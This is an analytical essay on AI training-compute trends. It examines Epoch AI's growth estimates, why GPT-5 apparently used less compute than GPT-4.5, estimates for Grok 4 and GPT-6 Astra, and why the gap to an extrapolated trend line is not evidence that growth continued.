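The study also argues that the trend "has held" since Sevilla and colleagues published their data in February 2022. Epoch AI had then found growth of 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010. For models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the estimate was again 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. This interval contains the earlier estimate, so the new data are consistent with the old trend.

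They are also consistent with much slower and much faster growth. The interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x a year, which over two and a quarter years multiplies compute by anything from 2.5 to about 260. It includes 2x and 3x a year, and even OpenAI's 2018 trend of doubling every 3.4 months, which is 11.5x a year. Epoch AI could equally have reported that the data were consistent with a slowdown to 3x a year. Epoch AI does point out how wide the interval is, but it states in the section's heading that the trend has held.

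The interval is too wide to exclude 3x because notable models vary enormously in size and the period was short. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between 4.4x and 3x is less than a fifth of the interval's width. A longer period would narrow the interval by adding models and spreading them over more time. If models kept appearing at the same pace, with the same scatter, and the fitted rate stayed at 4.4x, the interval would exclude 3x once the data covered a little over four years, in about the middle of 2026 (my calculation).

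Epoch AI's rate for the whole period, 4.1x a year with an interval of 3.7x to 4.6x, looks much more precise and excludes 3x, but it is weak evidence about the last two years. If growth had been 4.4x a year from 2010 and had dropped to 3x in February 2022, a straight line fitted to the whole period would still have had a slope of about 4.3x a year, assuming evenly spread release dates. If growth had instead stopped completely in February 2022, the slope would have been about 4.0x, still within the published interval. Recent models are overrepresented in the real data, so a slowdown would have lowered the slope somewhat more, but a change in the final two years has only a limited effect on a 14-year average.

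### How the answer depends on the day

The evidence from the largest models is stronger, because they scatter less. It has a different weakness. Epoch AI compared the line with the record on the days when GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra came out, when the record had just jumped. The table below gives the average growth since GPT-3 on other days as well, calculated from the estimates in Epoch AI's later table:

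| Date | Largest known model | Training compute, FLOP | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 2.5e24 | 3.1x |
| 14 March 2023 | Minerva (Google) | 2.7e24 | 2.2x |
| 15 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 4.5x |
| 6 December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 4.2x |
| 31 December 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 3.0x |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | 3.5e26 | 4.4x |
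| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0e26 | 4.2x |

The day before GPT-4's release, the record for training compute was a fifth of the value on the 4x-a-year line. At the end of 2024, the record was almost exactly on a 3x-a-year line from GPT-3, and seven weeks later Grok 3 raised it back above the 4x-a-year line.

The models between GPT-3 and GPT-4 also fit the extrapolated line less well than the study suggests. Epoch AI mentions Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM as record-breaking systems close to that line. But Megatron-Turing NLG's estimated 8.6e23 FLOP is less than half of what the 4x line gives for October 2021 and well below even the 3x line. PaLM is almost on the 3x line. The one exception is Google's FLAN 137B of September 2021, which the later table puts at 2.0e24 FLOP, between the 4x and 5x lines.

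Grok 3 and Grok 4 provide a better test than anything in the study, since xAI released them after Epoch AI had published its rate. On the day Grok 3 came out, the 4x and 5x lines from GPT-3 had reached 2.1e26 and 6.0e26 FLOP. Grok 3's estimated 3.5e26 FLOP is between them, as is the estimate of 4.6e26 in Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25. Grok 4 is also between the two lines, and both models used about six times the compute given by the 3x line (arithmetic). This is good evidence that the record grew 4–5x a year up to the middle of 2025, although both models come from one developer and, like the earlier comparisons, these were made just after the record had jumped.

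An older projection did less well. In 2022, before GPT-4, Epoch AI simulated future training compute, assuming that its recent growth, a doubling about every six months, would gradually slow to the pace of Moore's law. For the largest model of 2025, the simulations gave 7.9e25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1e25 to 1.4e26. Epoch AI labelled these figures "projections, not predictions", meaning that they extended past trends and weren't its best guess. The projection gives only the year, so its accuracy depends on the date used. On 1 January 2025, the largest known model was still Gemini Ultra, well inside the range. By July it was Grok 4, whose training compute was more than three times the top of the range.

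In a later article about GPT-5, Epoch AI wrote that the growth of training compute had slowed and would probably return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long".

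## GPT-5: the size the trend implied and the size that was built

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Extending the usual trends would have put its training compute at about 1e27 FLOP, roughly 50 times GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25. In September, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably been trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February.

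### Where the figure of 1e27 came from

One way to estimate GPT-5's training compute was to extrapolate from its version number. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had raised training compute by around 100x with each whole-number generation of GPT. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the online publication Transformer estimated that a GPT-5 that continued this pattern would have used 1e27 FLOP, a million times as much as GPT-2.

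The 100x-per-generation pattern is only approximate. Transformer's comparison implies about 1e21 FLOP for GPT-2, so the step to GPT-3 works out to about 310x and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to about 68x. Another 100x on top of GPT-4 would be 2.1e27, so the projection of 1e27 for GPT-5 is right only to the nearest order of magnitude. The pattern is also based on version numbers, which OpenAI chooses, rather than dates. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had kept that name, forecasters would have compared 1e27 with a different model, released six months earlier.

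Other forecasters started from dates or budgets and ended up in the same place. A comment on *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, a prediction-market question, began with Grok 3's 4.6e26 FLOP and a doubling time of about five months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected OpenAI to spend around $2 billion on compute for GPT-5. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before the release, it converted that sum to 1e27 FLOP. The table adds lines from GPT-4 at three growth rates (arithmetic):

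| Basis | Compute for a GPT-5 released in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| 100x GPT-4 | 2.1e27 |
| From GPT-4 at 5x a year | 1.0e27 |
| From Grok 3, doubling every five months | 1.0e27 |
| A budget of $2 billion | 1e27 |
| From GPT-4 at 4x a year | 5.9e26 |
| From GPT-4 at 3x a year | 2.9e26 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second and third rows are practically the same line, because Grok 3 was almost exactly on a 5x-a-year line from GPT-4 and doubling every five months is 5.3x a year. Only the budget is a separate argument, and it was also a forecast.

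### What GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used

OpenAI published no training compute figure for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more, but gives no number for GPT-5, so the comparison is more certain than any estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

In its estimate of OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, multiplying the low values gives 1.2e26 FLOP, and multiplying the high values gives 5.7e26.

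Epoch AI's dataset of notable models puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP, which is inside this range. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives only 6.4e25, marked "low-precision". Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, utilisation would have to be about 20% to give a total that low, well under the usual 30–50%, so the higher figure looks better supported. It is ten times GPT-4's compute, which is half a generation on the pattern of 100x per generation, and corresponds to growth of 3.2x a year between the two releases.

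If GPT-5 used less than 2.1e26 FLOP, the trend's implied 1e27 FLOP was at least 4.7x larger. With the highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, that minimum gap shrinks to less than 2x. The comparison with GPT-4.5 gives only an upper limit on GPT-5's compute, so neither minimum is a measurement of GPT-5.

The AI Futures Project had considered three ways OpenAI might build a GPT-5 of 1e27 FLOP, a model that did not exist. If post-training, the later stage of training, took 20% of the compute, the rest would train a base model two or three times the size of GPT-4.5. At 50%, OpenAI could use GPT-4.5 itself or a new model of similar size, and at 90% it would need a smaller one. The forecasters thought the 50% split slightly more likely. All three designs assumed the full 1e27 FLOP, so the choice between them couldn't show whether OpenAI would use that much.

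### Why OpenAI stopped short

Most of a language model's training used to be pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses. For the newer "reasoning models", post-training includes large-scale reinforcement learning. The model works through problems step by step, a program grades the answers, and training reinforces the successful attempts.

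Epoch AI explains that developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. After the new techniques appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4.5, assuming that pre-training cost $200 million and post-training cost $2 million. Tripling pre-training would therefore cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million.

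Developers could also use the new techniques to save money. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of better post-training match the performance of the $202 million model. These figures aren't estimates of what GPT-5 cost. The tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI also suggests in a footnote that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

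This explains why a smaller model could do better, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says the methods weren't ready. Post-training needs good data, which takes time to design and collect, and many trial runs, which take longer and use more compute on a bigger model. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, similarly guesses that OpenAI hadn't applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively because of the model's size. It adds that developers were short of suitable environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise.

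OpenAI could have waited, but it was under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and had seen this as a disaster.

The last explanation is a shortage of chips. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 of them. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users (inference). The remaining 56% is equivalent to 280,000 chips for all training and experiments. OpenAI could have done the run only by giving up most of its other research for months.

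OpenAI did not have enough chips to train GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's compute. You's calculation starts from the 25,000 older A100 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 and counts each H100 as three A100s, so a hundredfold increase would take about 800,000 H100s. In You's view, a 100x increase every two years was unrealistic because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. You thought an increase of that size every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing fivefold a year.

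Money was probably less of an obstacle. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, so the AI Futures Project's $2 billion run would have taken less than a quarter of it. OpenAI probably could have trained something near 1e27 FLOP by dropping other work, and chose not to because post-training offered larger gains at lower cost. These are outsiders' inferences, and Transformer's article relies heavily on Epoch AI's, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence.

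### The largest models and the best models

OpenAI wasn't alone in this. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which works out to growth of less than 1.6x a year. The compute of the largest models was growing 5x a year, enough for a 56-fold increase over the same period.

The estimates in Epoch AI's list show how far the two groups had separated by the middle of 2025:

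| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | 1.6x |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | 1.8x |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | 2.5x |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | 7x |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 22x |

Several of these figures are poorly supported. Epoch AI infers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute from Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which allows anything from half to almost five times GPT-4's compute. Claude Opus 4 may be an exception to the rule, but its estimate is speculative. Epoch AI's article also lists Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as passing the 3x mark without clearly beating its rivals, but the preliminary estimate in the list is below that mark. None of these errors would close the compute gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3.

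A trend fitted to the largest models is therefore weak evidence about the size of a particular company's next model, even if that company has the best models. In May 2025, Redwood Research noted that Grok 3 was roughly on the 4.5x-a-year trend, while other developers seemed to have released few models much larger than GPT-4 and kept them in service. The 1e27 forecast for GPT-5 applied the growth rate of the largest models to a model that turned out not to be among them.

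Redwood Research's best guess for future growth was about 3.5x a year, partly because it didn't expect training runs to keep getting longer. Even that rate would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute, since any trend line from GPT-4 that grows faster than 2.6x a year exceeds GPT-4.5's 2.1e26 FLOP by August 2025 (our calculation).

### What counts as training compute

The finding that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

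The final run is a small part of that spending. GPT-4.5's run cost about $370 million, or 7% of the 2024 total, assuming the middle of Epoch AI's ranges and $2 per H100-hour. A developer can thus spend far more on compute without increasing the size of its published models.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has produced, create a harder problem. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5, the larger model, to generate some of GPT-5's training data, and GPT-4.5's training compute is added to GPT-5's, then GPT-5's total will always be higher than GPT-4.5's, however small GPT-5's own run was. Epoch AI raises this possibility without claiming that it happened. Before GPT-5's release, the AI Futures Project guessed that OpenAI was regularly using its smartest models to teach the ones in training.

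Reasoning models also make it harder to count the compute used in a single run. Epoch AI's documentation includes pre-training in a model's training compute but records fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model, in a separate column. That distinction hardly mattered when post-training added 1%. For OpenAI's reasoning models up to the December 2024 preview of o3, Epoch AI assumed that post-training added between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Redwood Research guessed that reinforcement learning for the version of o3 released in April 2025 took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training. It measured chip time because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the same number of hours yields fewer operations. Switching between operations and chip time can by itself change the growth rate a forecaster gets.

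### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship, which it called GPT-6, to use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Post-training couldn't keep improving models with so little compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it again would then take as much compute as tripling pre-training. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips. Epoch AI warned that shortages of text or reinforcement-learning environments might still limit the increase, and Josh You didn't expect a new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

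OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, in its largest training run to date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the number of chips in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but wouldn't discuss the model's internal details. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists no estimate of the model's training compute among its publications dated 4 November to 3 December 2026.

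Still, the number of chips is enough for a rough test. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Grace Blackwell systems, which have a peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s per GPU. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass GPT-4.5's 2.1e26 FLOP in 24 days and reach 1e27 in 116 (arithmetic). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source.

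Epoch AI was therefore probably right that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, since only a very short or inefficient training run would have used less. It is unknown whether Astra reached the 1e27 FLOP once expected of GPT-5. A forecaster who assumed GPT-5 had used 1e27 FLOP and applied the old 100x increase again would have expected GPT-6 to use 1e29 FLOP, which would take Astra's 100,000 chips about 32 years.

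## Grok 4 and the gap that a 3x annual trend implies

In September 2026, more than a year after xAI released Grok 4, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. It is therefore the obvious starting point for extending a trend line to the present. A line that grows 3x a year from Grok 4 reaches 2.3e27 FLOP on 4 December 2026, a gap of 4.7x over Grok 4's compute. Other growth rates and starting points give gaps from almost nothing to 17x. An October estimate puts GPT-6 Astra at about twice Grok 4's compute.

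### How Epoch AI estimated Grok 4

xAI has published no training compute figure for Grok 4. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model came out without a model card or any description of how xAI had built it. The company did say that training had taken more than ten times as much processing power as the previous version.

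Taken literally, this would put Grok 4 above 3.5e27 FLOP, ten times the lower of Epoch AI's two estimates for Grok 3. Even 200,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would take almost 17 months to do such a run (arithmetic), and Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. xAI may have been referring only to reinforcement learning, which had previously been a small part of training.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 102 days. It started from the known details of Grok 3's training and assumed how much xAI had scaled it up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the estimate is significantly uncertain.

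Converting chip-hours to FLOP adds more uncertainty. At the H100's peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s, 246 million hours would yield 8.9e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 implies 56% utilisation. That is above the usual 30–50%, though xAI may have done part of the training in lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip handles faster. At 40% utilisation, the same hours give 3.5e26 FLOP, no more than Epoch AI's lower estimate for Grok 3.

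Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 GWh of electricity. It derived both figures from the chip-hours, so any error there affects both, and neither is independent support for the compute estimate. To estimate the electricity, it multiplied the chip-hours by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips rarely draw their maximum.

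### The newer estimate for GPT-6 Astra

Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, puts GPT-6 Astra's training compute at nearly 1e27 operations. It also gives this as more than 50 million times GPT-1's 1.8e19, so the estimate must be between 9e26 and 1e27. According to the article, all its figures are estimates because the large AI companies don't give details of how they train their systems.

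The estimate agrees with the earlier hardware calculation, in which Astra's chips reached 1e27 FLOP within the reported duration of the run. This agreement is only weak evidence, since the Times may have used the same inputs. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion adds no further evidence, because it is the number of chips multiplied by the reported duration and by $2.50–3.50 an hour.

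If the estimate is right, Astra is now the largest known system. Calculating from Grok 4 is still useful because it is the largest in the database that most forecasters use, but forecasters should then compare the implied compute with both models.

### The gap at three growth rates

From 9 July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, to 4 December 2026 is 513 days, or 1.40 years. At 3x a year, the line reaches

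$$5\times10^{26} \times 3^{1.40} \approx 2.3\times10^{27}$$

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and for a line that starts at GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 2.1e25 FLOP. All the values are calculated, and the last column rounds Astra's compute up to 1e27 FLOP.

| Line | Compute on 4 December 2026 | Gap to Grok 4 | Orders of magnitude | Years Grok 4 is behind | Gap to Astra |
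|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Grok 4, 3x a year | 2.3e27 | 4.7x | 0.67 | 1.40 | 2.3x |
| From Grok 4, 4x a year | 3.5e27 | 7.0x | 0.85 | 1.40 | 3.5x |
| From Grok 4, 5x a year | 4.8e27 | 9.6x | 0.98 | 1.40 | 4.8x |
| From GPT-4, 3x a year | 1.3e27 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.3x |
| From GPT-4, 4x a year | 3.7e27 | 7.3x | 0.87 | 1.44 | 3.7x |
| From GPT-4, 5x a year | 8.4e27 | 17x | 1.23 | 1.75 | 8.4x |

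Changing the starting point from Grok 4 to GPT-4 nearly halves the gap at 3x a year, increases it by three quarters at 5x, and barely changes it at 4x, because the record grew 3.9x a year between the two models. A 3x line from GPT-4 had reached only 2.7e26 FLOP when Grok 4 came out. Grok 4 used 1.9 times as much compute, so restarting the line at Grok 4 raises it by that factor. Grok 4 fell short of a 5x line from GPT-4, so restarting that line at Grok 4 removes the shortfall from the gap.

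The estimate of Grok 4's training compute could easily be wrong by a factor of 3, in which case growth of 3x a year would imply anywhere from 7.8e26 to 7.0e27 FLOP in December 2026. The gap would still be 4.7x, because Grok 4's compute cancels out. Quoting the gap to one decimal place therefore suggests much more precision than the implied compute has. If the line starts from GPT-4 instead, the same error would put the gap anywhere from 0.8x to 7.5x, and at 0.8x Grok 4 would still be above the line today.

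### The largest disclosed run

The training compute figures for Grok 4 and Astra are both estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The largest completed run on that list with enough published information for a direct calculation is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024. Meta reported that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training compute was 3.8e25 FLOP.

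Two larger models come close to qualifying. Meta published the same details for Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training, which gives a preliminary figure of 5.2e25. For Grok 3, xAI and its owner Elon Musk made statements about the hardware and the training time, but Epoch AI had to estimate the rest. A developer may have disclosed a larger run since Epoch AI compiled the list, which would reduce the gaps below.

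The 3x-a-year line from Grok 4 is now at 62 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and 45 times that of Behemoth. Most of the 62x gap comes from Grok 4 itself, which used an estimated 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1. The assumed growth since July 2025 supplies the remaining factor of 4.7. A large gap to the last disclosed model mostly reflects how long ago the leading developers stopped publishing.

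A line could also start at Llama 3.1. At 3x annual growth, it reaches 5.1e26 FLOP by 4 December 2026, 2.37 years after the model's release, which is almost exactly Grok 4's estimated compute. So a forecaster who trusts only disclosed figures would conclude that Grok 4, a 17-month-old model, is on today's trend line. With the same growth rate and end date, the line reaches 1.0x Grok 4's compute if it starts at Llama 3.1, 2.5x if it starts at GPT-4 and 4.7x if it starts at Grok 4 itself.

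### The end date

The choice of end date has a similar effect on the growth rate that a forecaster measures. The table gives the average annual growth of the record since GPT-4 (arithmetic):

| End of the period | Largest known system | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3.9x |
| 2 September 2026 | Grok 4 | 2.5x |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3.0x |
| 4 December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2.8x |
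| 4 December 2026, leaving out the Astra estimate | Grok 4 | 2.3x |

When Grok 4 came out, the training-compute record was growing by close to 4x a year. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the average has since dropped to 2.3x a year, which is as consistent with growth that has stalled as with slow growth.

On the day of Astra's release, a 3x-a-year line from GPT-4 stood at 9.5e26 FLOP, practically the same as Astra's estimate. Any two points define some growth rate, and the rate between GPT-4 and Astra is 3.0x a year, so the match doesn't test a 3x rate that a forecaster picked after seeing both estimates. Between Grok 4 and Astra, the record grew only 1.7x to 1.8x a year. Even that is uncertain, because if Grok 4 used 2.8e26 FLOP, about what its chip-hours give at 30% utilisation, Astra would also be on a 3x line from Grok 4.

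### Where 3x comes from

Epoch AI estimates in its September 2026 summary that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Growth at those rates since Grok 4 would give a gap of 7.0x to 12x. A 3x annual trend therefore assumes that growth has slowed. The interval doesn't rule out slower growth in the past year and a half, because it covers the average rate since 2020.

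Several older fits support a trend of about 3x a year. Growth could also slow to about that rate, because Epoch AI has estimated that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 and that this source could run out. Removing a third of 5x annual growth on a logarithmic scale leaves 5^(2/3), or about 2.9x a year. But Epoch AI expects any such slowdown after 2027, so it doesn't justify using 3x for 2025 and 2026.

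The figure may also sound familiar because several related quantities grow by about that much:

| Quantity | Measured in | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | Dollars | 3x |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023–2025 | Gigawatts | 3.1x |
| Capacity of the world's AI chips since 2022 | Operations per second | 3.3x |
| Cost of training frontier models | Dollars | 3.5x |
| Training compute of frontier language models | Total operations | 5x |

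The first row comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which gives 4x for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* shows OpenAI's capacity rising from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Emberson measured the world's AI chips in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The last two rows come from the *Trends in AI* dashboard.

None of the first four can replace the fifth. A developer's spending can grow without its largest training run growing, as with GPT-5. A run can also grow without a bigger budget. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, so OpenAI could make a run several times larger by moving money from other work.

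AI chip performance per dollar has also risen 1.49x a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If OpenAI spent 3x as much each year and devoted the same share to its largest run, that run's compute would grow about 4.5x a year. By the same calculation, the 3.5x annual growth in training costs implies 5.2x growth in training compute, close to the fitted 5x. Applying a 3x spending trend directly to FLOP therefore gives too small a gap.

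Researchers often estimate that algorithmic efficiency also improves by around 3x a year, which means developers need about a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, matching a model that took 9e26 FLOP to train one year would take 3e26 the next. These gains don't increase the amount of compute a training run uses. Some forecasters multiply them by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in "effective compute", which is much faster than either.

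### Why the gap is not evidence that growth continued

At 3x a year from Grok 4, the gap on 4 December 2026 is 4.7x, which is 3 to the power of 1.40. This calculation doesn't depend on any model trained after Grok 4. The gap would be the same if a laboratory had since secretly trained a model with 1e28 FLOP, if nobody had trained anything larger than Grok 4, or if every laboratory had shut down its clusters in August 2025.

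Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the same point more formally. Let *G* be the result of the calculation:

$$\frac{P(\text{trend held}\mid G)}{P(\text{trend broke}\mid G)} = \frac{P(\text{trend held})}{P(\text{trend broke})} \times \frac{P(G\mid\text{trend held})}{P(G\mid\text{trend broke})}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the result was in the two cases. Since the calculation is certain to give 4.7x in both, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance that compute had kept growing should still think so after working out the gap.

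The gap between Grok 4 and the 3x-a-year trend line grows by about 10% a month and will reach a factor of ten in mid-August 2027, whatever developers do before then.

The line from GPT-4 is slightly different, since its 2.5x gap does contain some information. It is the product of two factors:

$$2.5 \approx \frac{2.7\times10^{26}}{5\times10^{26}} \times 3^{1.40} \approx 0.54 \times 4.7$$

The first factor compares the line with Grok 4 at its release. That comparison could have come out differently, so it is evidence about growth from March 2023 to July 2025. The second factor is the same assumed growth as before, so the 2.5x gap provides no evidence about growth over the past 17 months.

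Forecasting questions about actual runs avoid this problem. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 operations before June 2027, and it starts from Grok 4's 5e26. A 3x-a-year line from Grok 4 passed 1e27 in late February 2026. That doesn't help answer the question, which requires evidence of an actual run. Astra's estimate of nearly 1e27 is relevant evidence, but it is too uncertain and too close to the threshold to settle it.

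### Doesn't a long trend deserve some trust?

Critics could fairly object that this understates the evidence for the trend. In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, through several generations of chips and large changes in what developers train. A trend that has lasted this long probably didn't stop when developers stopped publishing. Epoch AI recommends 4–5x a year as a baseline expectation, before adjusting for possible bottlenecks or speed-ups. On this view, 2.3e27 FLOP is a reasonable, even cautious, guess at the size of the largest run by December 2026.

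In July 2025, the trend was a good reason to bet that there would be a larger model than Grok 4 within 17 months. The known causes of growth also supported that bet. Most of the increase has come from higher spending, with some help from better hardware, and at the time spending was still rising and hardware was still improving. OpenAI's next training run may use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as Astra's, though Nvidia's chief executive gave no date for it.

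But this support comes from the past data and the causes, which forecasters had before they calculated any gap. The calculation multiplies the rate from those data forward, so counting the result as further evidence for the rate would count the same data twice. A forecaster with fifteen years of data behind a 3x rate and another who picked 3x at random both get a gap of 4.7x. The first has better reasons for taking 2.3e27 seriously, but only because of the fifteen years of data.

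The long record doesn't support 3x a year either. Someone who relies on that record should use 4x or 5x a year, which imply gaps of 7.0x and 9.6x. Anyone who chooses 3x is giving some weight to other considerations against the record, and needs to defend them.

OpenAI's 2018 trend also had almost six years of data behind it when growth in the record nearly stopped. A forecaster in spring 2021 could have raised the same objection, and the gap would have kept growing at the rate the trend implied. Lyzhov found the slowdown by looking for actual models. Such a search is much harder in 2026, and deciding how much to conclude from finding nothing is a separate problem. Still, an estimate such as Astra's, however rough, gives forecasters some information about growth after Grok 4, because it could have come out above or below the line.

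### How to word the result

The tripling rate is an assumption, and 4.7 times Grok 4's training compute is what the largest models would use if that trend had continued. Nobody has identified models of that scale. It would therefore be wrong to write, "Training compute has continued to triple every year, so the largest models now use about 4.7 times as much as Grok 4."

A correct version is longer and puts the projection and the estimate for a real model in separate sentences: "If the largest training run had grown 3x a year from Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP, it would have reached about 2.3e27 FLOP by 4 December 2026, or 4.7 times Grok 4. The largest known model, GPT-6 Astra, was trained with an estimated compute of just under 1e27 FLOP." Because the first sentence gives the rate, the starting point and the date, readers can substitute their own.

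The 4.7x gap comes from the same multiplication, so it would be unchanged if a laboratory had trained a 2.3e27 FLOP model last month and told no one. It therefore doesn't measure a slowdown among AI developers, though it is as easy to misread that way as the opposite way.

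## What is known of the undisclosed models of 2026

Only information about particular training runs can show whether the largest ones kept growing after Grok 4. The best evidence would be a developer's parameter and token counts for a new model, or a figure from an auditor who had seen the records. Outsiders have the number of chips and an unconfirmed duration for Astra, enough for a rough estimate. They have less for most other leading models of 2026. Forecasters have turned instead to benchmark scores, prices, data-centre capacity, spending and, since November, a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict code.

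Evidence of one very large training run would be enough to show that growth continued. Showing that it stopped is harder, because a forecaster would have to know the largest run at every developer with enough chips.

### Missing figures

When developers don't publish compute figures, the largest known training run is only a minimum for the largest actual one, and the missing figures aren't a random sample. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP gives no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether another 22 models belong on the list.

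Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The missing data is mostly on new models from leading developers, which are the ones that would show whether growth had continued. A trend fitted without them could therefore be wrong, whereas randomly missing data would make it less precise but still roughly right.

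Sometimes the public doesn't know that a model exists. On 5 November 2026, the research nonprofit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, and another that dates from 2022. A forecaster who listed Anthropic's released models in October would have missed all four. Anthropic hasn't published their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them used more than Grok 4.

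### How much silence counts

Let *d* be the probability that a larger run, if there were one, would have become public by now. If the run exists, the probability of silence is 1 − *d*. If it doesn't, silence is certain, assuming that nobody falsely claims to have done it. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{odds after silence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1}$$

Astra's estimate has already broken the silence about runs larger than Grok 4, so the example below is about a run of at least 2.3e27 FLOP, the compute on the 3x-a-year line. It shows what silence does to a forecaster who starts with a 50% or 70% belief in such a run:

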